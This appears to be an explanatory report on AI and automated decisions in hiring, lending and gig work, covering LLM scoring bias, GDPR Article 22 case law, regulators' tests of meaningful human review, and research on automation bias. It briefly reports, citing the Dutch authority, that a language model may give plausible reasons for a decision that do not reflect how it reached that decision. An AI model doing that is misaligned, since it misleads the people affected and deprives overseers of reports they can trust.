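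*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, a 2025 study by An, Huang and colleagues, tested whether models score CVs differently depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. Among applicants with similar qualifications, women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that, at a given score threshold, these differences could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

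Earlier work had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove differences between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested this on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Despite the instruction, interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

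The two studies agree about women but reach opposite results for Black men, so a company cannot infer from published research whom its own system will favour. Developers have since replaced these commercial models with newer ones, which may behave differently. A company still needs to test the exact model and instructions it uses, and to repeat the test when either changes. Reading applications one by one is a poor substitute, because nobody can see a gap of two percentage points in a single application.

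### Decisions without reasons

Even a correct rejection is a problem if the company cannot explain it, because the applicant cannot check it. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically refused. He asked the lender for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Without that explanation, he could not have known he had a reason to contest the refusal.

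The case appears in the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, published on 21 April 2026, on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft says a company must describe its process to everyone in advance. If a person asks about a particular decision, the company must also tell them which personal data it used, how much each factor counted, and how the data led to the outcome.

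Whether a company can do this depends on its software. The authority's example of an easy case is a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, so anyone can see how size affects the price. Software with many interacting factors needs additional techniques. One technique estimates how much each factor contributed, and might show that the receptionist's lack of call-centre work lowered her score by nine points. Another looks for a change that would have altered the result, such as two years in a call centre. The authority warns that these techniques may still leave out too much for a person to check the decision, so companies may have to add more information.

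The data protection authority sees no adequate technique yet for explaining decisions made by opaque models, including large neural networks. Organisations that use these models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duty to explain, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026).

The authority rejects asking a language model for its reasons as a solution, because a model can support its answer without describing how it reached that answer. For example, a model may answer that the square root of 9 is 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. Similarly, a model could write that the receptionist lacks call-centre experience when adding that experience to her CV would not have changed her score. She would waste her time if she acted on this reasonable-sounding explanation.

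Mondaq counts the draft among the strictest positions so far and says it suggests that lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model may be "practically impossible". It also offers the counterargument that the relevant laws generally do not require a perfect reconstruction of every calculation. A company can still disclose the data, the rules it gave the model, the version, the tests it ran and the options for human review. These disclosures would help an auditor but would not explain to the receptionist why she scored 46.

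The authority closed its consultation on 26 May 2026. It announced in the programme for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, that it would publish the guidance later in the year. It also pointed to the growing use of language models in workplace software, where a company might start using one for decisions without having chosen it for that purpose.

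In October the authority warned about automated decisions in debt collection, which can be expensive for the people concerned. It had examined 29 agencies and found that some made decisions entirely automatically. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that agencies use AI to search public registers and social media and to estimate the chance of collecting a debt. Katja Mur, an authority board member, called for an employee "of flesh and blood" who can account for the decision. The industry association agreed that a person should assess decisions with serious consequences, but could not say whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

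An employee can explain a decision only if she made it herself. A recruiter who reads the receptionist's application and decides afresh can give her own reasons, even if the software is opaque, but if she only confirms the 46, she knows no more about it than the receptionist does.

### Where formulas beat experts

These limits do not show that human judgement is better. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same information about a person.

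*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, people think the information over informally and sometimes discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, they put it through a fixed procedure such as an equation. For example, to predict whether a student will drop out, a counsellor could read the student's grades, test results and interview notes and form an opinion, or she could give each item a number and combine them with an equation. The mechanical method can still include human judgment, such as an interviewer's rating, but the final step of combining the information follows the fixed procedure.

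Meehl concluded that the roughly twenty comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction available in 1954 strongly favoured the statistical method. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making the comparison a central question in applied psychology and with analysing the logic of clinical inference carefully and even-handedly.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5% in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical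 versus Statistical Prediction*.

The many cases where a formula only matches an expert also matter to a company, because the formula is still faster and cheaper. It also treats identical applications the same way, while a recruiter may judge the same application differently on different days.

However, this research is weak evidence for AI products in general. It tested fixed procedures, mostly much simpler than today's software, against known outcomes. A language model that nobody has checked against the performance of real employees lacks that evidence, and if its scores vary from run to run, it also lacks the consistency of an equation. The retailer can rely on Meehl's argument only after it has shown that its scores predict how well people do the job.

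### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

That is difficult to show because an organisation usually sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. The retailer will never learn how the 600 rejected applicants would have performed. Courts have the same problem with bail, where the most careful attempt to solve it has been made.

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law told judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict that risk, and compared its choices with the judges'.

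Researchers can observe whether a released defendant comes back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. He may look harmless in the records, but the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the records leave out. Assuming he would behave like released defendants with similar records could make the algorithm look better than it is.

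The researchers got around part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and picks the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 free in each group, and the researchers can count how many failed to return without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. The algorithm's additional detentions prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' did.

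This method can test only which additional defendants to jail, beyond those the lenient judges jailed. To estimate the effect of using the algorithm for everyone, the researchers had to predict how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, then check how much hidden differences might change the answer. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. They also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

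These results are simulated, and no court had used the algorithm. Results in practice would also depend on how often judges departed from it and in which cases. The public decisions studied had a fairly clear outcome, whereas a retailer would have to define a good employee before it could measure results.

The algorithm can estimate how many people would miss their court dates at each jailing rate, but how many missed dates justify jailing one more person is a value judgment. The retailer makes a similar judgment when it rejects everyone below 50, because a lower threshold would keep some good applicants but require more interviews. Better data would make these estimates more precise, but someone would still have to choose the threshold. It makes little sense to leave that choice to individual recruiters, because applicants would then face different standards depending on who opened their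 file.

### The broken leg

Meehl did allow that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema. The expert knows that the man has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account, and can safely predict that he will stay at home.

This exception is narrow. The biographical article *Paul Meehl* explains that the broken leg is an objective fact, which an observer can establish with high accuracy, and that it is closely connected with staying at home. An expert who overrules the formula because the man "doesn't seem in the mood" is relying on an impression. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg and should therefore rarely, if ever, disregard a valid formula.

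The example suggests that the software's limits justify human review only where the reviewer has information or authority that the software lacks. At the retailer, the person with that information or authority is often not the recruiter.

| Limit | What a person needs to correct it | Who could have it at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A reliable source for the fact | A recruiter who can phone the applicant or a former employer |
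| Changed conditions | Recent results from many cases, and power to stop the software | An analyst together with a manager |
| Stand-in target | Data on the real goal, and power to change the target | The managers who order the software, with its developer |
| Rare case | Knowledge of the unusual background, or time to ask about it | A recruiter |
| Unstable or biased language model | Repeated tests on many applications | An analyst |
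| No reasons for the applicant | The full application, and power to decide afresh | A recruiter |
| Choice of values | Authority to set priorities | Senior managers |

Passing the test does not guarantee a better decision. The doctors in the hospital study had information and authority but still corrected little of the bias.

The test also makes the receptionist's case less clear than it first appeared. Her nine years at a hotel front desk were in her CV, but the software gave them little weight. A recruiter who gave them more would be combining the same information differently, and experts have usually done this worse than formulas. The recruiter would have better reason to disagree with the software if the retailer had hardly ever employed hotel staff, because the low weight would then be based on very few cases. The recruiter could also phone the hotel. If the manager said that the receptionist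 had spent half of each day settling guests' complaints, the recruiter would have information that the software lacked.

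## When does the law treat a decision as made by a person?

A recruiter who phones the hotel and then invites the receptionist has made the decision herself. If she instead clicks "confirm" beside the score of 46 without opening the file, European and British regulators would probably treat the decision as solely automated, even though the retailer's records show her name. A solely automated decision may be unlawful. If it is lawful, the applicant has additional rights, such as the right to ask for a fresh decision by a person.

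### The conditions of Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The article covers only decisions that meet all of these conditions.

There has to be a *decision* about a particular person. The receptionist's rejection qualifies, but the retailer's forecast that it will need forty new people does not.

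The decision must also rest *solely* on automated processing. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities settled in 2018 reject a literal reading of that word, which would let a company escape the rule by having an employee press a button. As *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a symbolic gesture is not enough.

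Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. A *legal* effect changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of *similarly significant* effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The retailer would therefore struggle to argue that a rejected job application is too trivial to count.

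A company may still take such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and suitably protects the person, or if the person has explicitly consented. The contract and consent exceptions are of limited use to employers. Consent must be freely given, which it isn't if an applicant fears that refusing will lose her the job. The contract exception depends on necessity. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. The retailer has a thousand, which a recruiter could read in about 83 hours at five minutes each. That is expensive, but a court may well find it possible. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

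When a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Meaningful human involvement before a decision takes it outside Article 22 altogether, but a decision that a human reviews only afterwards is still solely automated and still needs an exception. Even an excellent appeals desk would therefore not by itself make the retailer's 600 automatic rejections lawful.

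### When the score is already the decision

Many companies buy their scores from someone else, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, faced this problem in a dispute involving SCHUFA, the German credit agency.

A bank had refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it reached the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

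In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated OQ's score, had argued that the score was only preparation for the bank's decision. On that view, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency had made no decision and the bank did not know how the score was calculated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that this would create "a lacuna in legal protection".

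TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's commentary, describes how the judges applied each condition. They read "decision" broadly, so that it can include a calculated score. The calculation was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The effect was significant because a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this means that it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

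For companies that sell hiring software in Europe, the ruling has an effect similar to that of Judge Lin's reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday*. A vendor can't avoid Article 22 merely because its customer sends the rejection letter. Whether the article applies to the vendor depends on how closely the customer follows the software's scores, which the vendor may not know. If two retailers bought the same software, and recruiters at the first regularly departed from the scores while recruiters at the second never did, only the second retailer's use would clearly bring the vendor under Article 22.

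The judges did not say how often a customer must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. Even if they had, a high rate of agreement would not show whether a person had reviewed the files. A recruiter who reads every file carefully and finds the software right 97% of the time can have the same agreement rate as one who reads nothing and occasionally departs from its recommendation by mistake. Telling them apart requires evidence of what each did with the file, and Uber could not produce such evidence when its drivers went to court.

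### The Uber drivers and the team in Kraków

Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The decision was final, and the drivers could no longer earn money through the app. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

Uber replied that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, describes the procedure as Uber presented it. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two employees of an operational risk team then took the final step, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver.

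On paper, this arrangement is better than most companies describe, because it has identifiable reviewers, a second opinion, information beyond the output and the power to decline. The court of first instance accepted it as human involvement in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023.

The appeal judges wanted to know what the employees had contributed, and Uber did not explain it well enough. There was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team worked in Kraków, and that the judges had no examples or figures for cases it had settled on the basis of a call to the driver after a warning and a temporary block. They concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain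 Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer.

The judges ruled differently in the fourth driver's case. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed that. The interview made real human involvement plausible enough for the judges.

An interview gives the driver a chance to supply facts that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour, but it is imperfect evidence because the interviewer may have already made up her mind. The ruling doesn't require every reviewer to speak to the person concerned. The missing conversations counted against Uber because it had little other evidence. A company that stores its reviewers' reasons, and can point to cases in which they cleared someone the software had flagged, would be in a much stronger position even if its reviewers never spoke to anyone concerned.

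The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. In their cases and two related ones against Uber and the taxi platform Ola, the judges required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The judges answered that these concerns might justify withholding some details, but that withholding everything was disproportionate.

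Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of €824,990,000

A separate case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers badly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. It did not decide on automated deactivations until August 2026.

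The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

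Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

Uber's €825 million fine was about 1.85% of its worldwide annual turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025 (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The GDPR caps fines at 4% of turnover, so Uber's was a little under half of the maximum.

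Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine, and has filed an appeal. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says that it ended the practices years ago and that its current policies provide for human review and appeals. The Dutch authority also says that Uber has stopped the practices.

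The reply leaves part of the case largely unanswered. Even if Uber proves that a person took every permanent decision, the temporary blocks would still be at issue, and Uber has publicly said only that those were usually short. A driver who cannot work for a week may miss the rent, so a court could still find the effect significant. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. It may still lead a court to reduce the fine, since the number of people affected is relevant to the amount.

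IO+ expects the appeal to clarify the line between a flag for human review and an automatic decision. That will happen only if the judges find that reviewers were involved and then examine their work. If the judges agree that there were no reviewers, the case is easy to decide and will offer little guidance on recruiters who review decisions too quickly. The 2023 rulings are more useful to a company with reviewers, because the team in Kraków did exist in those cases but failed to convince the judges.

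In May 2025 the Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective handling of complaints. The foundation WIE International has also brought a class action against Uber over pay and the allocation of rides, which it regards as solely automated decisions under Article 22. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, claims that 48% of drivers in a Dutch data set came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These allegations rest on a preliminary estimate the foundation commissioned, and no court has confirmed them.

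The class action concerns decisions that are harder to review than those in the deactivation cases. Two employees can examine a fraud file, but nobody can review every ride offer before it appears on a driver's phone. If a court agrees that setting a fare or allocating a ride falls under Article 22, Uber could not comply by adding a reviewer. It would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how the system works.

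### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. PPC Land still described them as a proposal in August 2026. The proposed changes are separate from the changes to the EU's AI Act that entered into force in July 2026.

The new text would replace the individual's right with a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also make clear that a company can use automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would mainly affect the contract exception. A rejected applicant can now argue that the retailer didn't need to automate because a recruiter could have read a thousand files, but under the proposal that argument would no longer be enough.

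According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. Uber might have found it easier to argue that its contracts with drivers required automated checks. That argument would not affect the separate finding that Uber gave drivers too little information.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. Under the rules in force since 5 February 2026, companies may generally take solely automated decisions with significant effects if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data. A company also cannot take such decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a list of pre-approved purposes in the public interest.

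The new Article 22A also defines the central term. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in a draft of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects the person to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
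- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the company should keep a record of what she did. She has to be involved before the company applies the decision.

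Companies call four arrangements human review, but only reviewing every case can pass this test. The ICO explicitly rejects spot checks, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Review on appeal also fails under the ICO's example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and looks at a case only if the customer objects. Someone who monitors a dashboard doesn't assess individual decisions. The specialists who designed the system don't count as human involvement either, because they did their work long before the receptionist applied.

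An employee can rely heavily on a machine without the decision counting as automated. In another of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags that a worker has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The decision is the manager's even if she agrees with every flag, provided she considers whether a warning is right for each worker.

The draft also distinguishes making a decision from applying a rule that a person has set. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards made its decision when it chose the cards, and the till only applies it. The retailer probably could not use this argument to defend its threshold, even though a manager chose to reject everyone below 50. The threshold is a simple rule, but the score it is applied to is an evaluation of the applicant, and the ICO treats an outcome based on such an evaluation as a decision.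 A delivery company that filters out applicants without a driving licence would have a stronger argument.

### Red, amber and green

The ICO also examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools in a March 2026 report. According to its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand. However, the evidence suggested that the decisions were solely automated. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates, and employers could not consistently show what they had done to prevent this.

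In one example, a recruitment tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one and had training, full information and the power to decide otherwise.

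One recruitment process can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, and the law may treat two applicants for the same job differently. A green candidate whose answers the manager weighs up has had a human decision, but a red candidate has not, so the company owes her the safeguards. At the retailer, the decisions on the 300 files in the middle would count as human if the recruiter reads them properly, but the 600 rejections would not.

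To determine whether a person made the decision, a company has to find out what the manager does with the red files. It cannot tell from its software's settings or its training manual, both of which were sound in the ICO's example.

The ICO lets employers either give every candidate meaningful human involvement or keep the automated rejections and apply the safeguards. The second option may be more honest for a retailer with little money for recruiters, because applicants would learn that software had rejected them and could ask for a person to look again. That is more than they get when a manager glances at red files and counts that as a review.

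The draft guidance was still open for consultation when the ICO published the study, so the details of the test may change. Those changes will not affect the definition in Article 22A, which Parliament wrote into law.

Some employers say they reject applicants without any human review. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% reported that they automated rejections entirely.

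### Newer rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act instead sets duties according to what a company uses an AI system for. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. The duties for systems used in these ways apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary information), and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is in addition to the Act's general duty on AI literacy in Article 4.

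Neither article requires a person to look at every application. The form of oversight depends on the risk and the context, so monitoring may be enough in some cases. But an employer has to comply with both Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. It could meet Article 14 with a system that lets recruiters override any score, and still breach Article 22 because they never read the low-scoring applications.

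California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, which companies already using it must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, where "substantially replaces" means that the output is used without human involvement. Under a test close to the ICO's, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

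Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that materially influences an important decision, so it can apply to a system even when a human makes the final decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader AI law from 2024.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California privacy rules | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-risk use, such as screening job applicants | Technology that replaces a person in a significant decision, for example about a job, a loan or housing | Technology that materially influences such a decision |
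| Reviewer's duty | Understand the system, watch for automation bias, override where needed | Interpret the output, analyse other relevant information, have authority to change the decision | Meaningful review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Remedy for the person | Notice, and an explanation under Article 86 | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or in some cases an appeal to a person | Notice, an explanation, correction of wrong data, and human review |
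| Enforcement | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of these duties | The privacy agency and the state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

Colorado's statute leaves details to rules from the attorney general, so a company has to read both. The phrase "commercially reasonable" could matter a great deal, because a retailer may argue that it cannot reasonably reconsider 600 rejected applications for jobs on its customer service desk. An applicant has no obvious way to check that claim.

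Another Californian measure, SB 947, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. It would start on 1 July 2027.

### Can a company leave the law by naming a reviewer?

Critics object that if a law applies only when no human is involved, companies will have a reason to add one. A company can put a recruiter's name on each rejection and claim that the law doesn't apply, at little cost and without changing any outcomes. An earlier draft of California's rules also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that part, so the rules on automated decisions no longer apply to a company with a real reviewer.

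New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law does not require human review, but whether it applies depends on the human's role in the decision. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. An employer that describes the tool's score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it has no duties under the law.

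*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have posted the documents where they are hard to find, and some may have decided that their recruiters' involvement meant the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, so the researchers call this "null compliance".

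The city's enforcement did not clear up the matter. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city had relied mainly on complaints and received two in the period.

These studies only partly support the critics. They show that a law can have little visible effect when companies judge for themselves whether it covers them. But the researchers had no access to employers' hiring decisions, so they could not determine how many New York employers used a token reviewer to avoid being covered.

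Regulators do not count a token reviewer as human involvement, and they are right as a matter of law. The ICO requires reviewers to be actively involved in each decision. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 says that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. The Amsterdam judges applied the same principle to a company that had done more than name a reviewer. A company that passes the test honestly has also done much of what the law is meant to achieve, so there is little reason to call that a loophole.

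In practice, however, the company is the first to apply the test. If it decides that its recruiters are meaningfully involved, it will not tell applicants about an automated decision, so they will not know there is anything to dispute. The ICO found that most employers in its study had classified themselves too favourably. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's survey found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. The Uber drivers noticed because they lost their income overnight, and they had organisations to help them. An applicant who receives another rejection is much less likely to go to court.

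Even honest human review can leave people with fewer rights. The Amsterdam judges held that people have a right to an explanation of the software only when a decision is solely automated, so the fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed, did not get the information that the other three won. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. He points out that the Austrian authority took a broader view in 2020. He also noted in 2023 that the draft AI Act contained no right to an explanation that would fill the gap.

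Under Article 86 of the final Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the output of most systems in Annex III can ask the company to explain the system's role in it, even if a human made the decision. Hiring software also remains in the high-risk category when a company names a human reviewer. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human's decision, but never those that profile people. Once these rules apply, a European retailer that uses software to score applicants will have to meet them even if its recruiter reads every application.

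## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

A recruiter would satisfy the regulators if she opened every file, had the authority to change the result and thought about each case, but she might still agree with a wrong score. In experiments, people with AI support correct some of the software's mistakes, but they also adopt mistakes they would not have made alone and overturn some correct outputs. Whether they do more good than harm depends largely on how well they perform the task without help.

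### Why people accept a wrong output

Suppose the retailer's software gives an applicant 58 points and recommends rejecting him. His CV, open next to the score, contains good reasons to doubt the recommendation, but the recruiter confirms it anyway. This is automation bias, which can have several causes.

After weeks in which the software has seemed reliable, a reviewer may skim its recommendations and spend the time on interviews instead. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people rely on a system more with each satisfactory use, while serious failures are too rare to make them cautious again. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how quickly this reliance grows.

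Checking also takes more effort per mistake as the software improves. If 40 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, the recruiter reads seven or eight files for every mistake she could find. If 6 are wrong, she reads 50. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. A company could even have a rational reason to prefer less reliable software, because its reviewers would stay alert.

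A recruiter who does read the file can still be influenced by *anchoring*, the tendency of a number seen first to affect a later estimate. On her own, she might have given the applicant 75 points. With the AI's score of 58 in mind, she notices the short stay at his last job and settles on 64.

Disagreeing with the software is also riskier for a recruiter than agreeing with it. If she confirms a mistaken rejection, nobody finds out, but if she overrides the software and the new employee leaves after a month, her manager can look up who invited him. So she may confirm a rejection even when she believes it is probably wrong. Paying closer attention would not change that, but a different reaction from her manager might.

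### Why people reject a right one

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An obvious mistake can cause it. If the software recommends someone who uploaded a blank CV, the recruiter may distrust its next fifty recommendations, although one absurd result is weak evidence that the others are wrong.

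The recruiter can make both errors on the same afternoon. She is likely to rely on the software when she has no opinion, such as about a technical certificate she has never heard of, and more likely to resist it when she has a strong one, such as about whether somebody would be good with customers. Neither reaction depends on whether the software is right, so reviewers can have a low catch rate and a high wrongful override rate at once.

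### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and both together. The paper compared them using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread).

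People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An employer that gives software to recruiters who had been working without it may therefore see better decisions, while one that adds recruiters to software that already outperforms them may lose accuracy.

One set of experiments in the collection helps to explain this. The researchers kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

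| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

In both tasks, the AI made 27 mistakes per 100 cases. With people involved, the number rose to 31 for hotel reviews, so participants introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. For birds it fell to 10, so they corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes (63%).

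Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but the results across their collection of studies fit it. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). This is a problem for companies, because they have little reason to buy software that does a job worse than their staff. Predicting job performance from a CV is probably more like spotting fake hotel reviews than identifying birds, since experts rarely beat formulas at predicting human behaviour.

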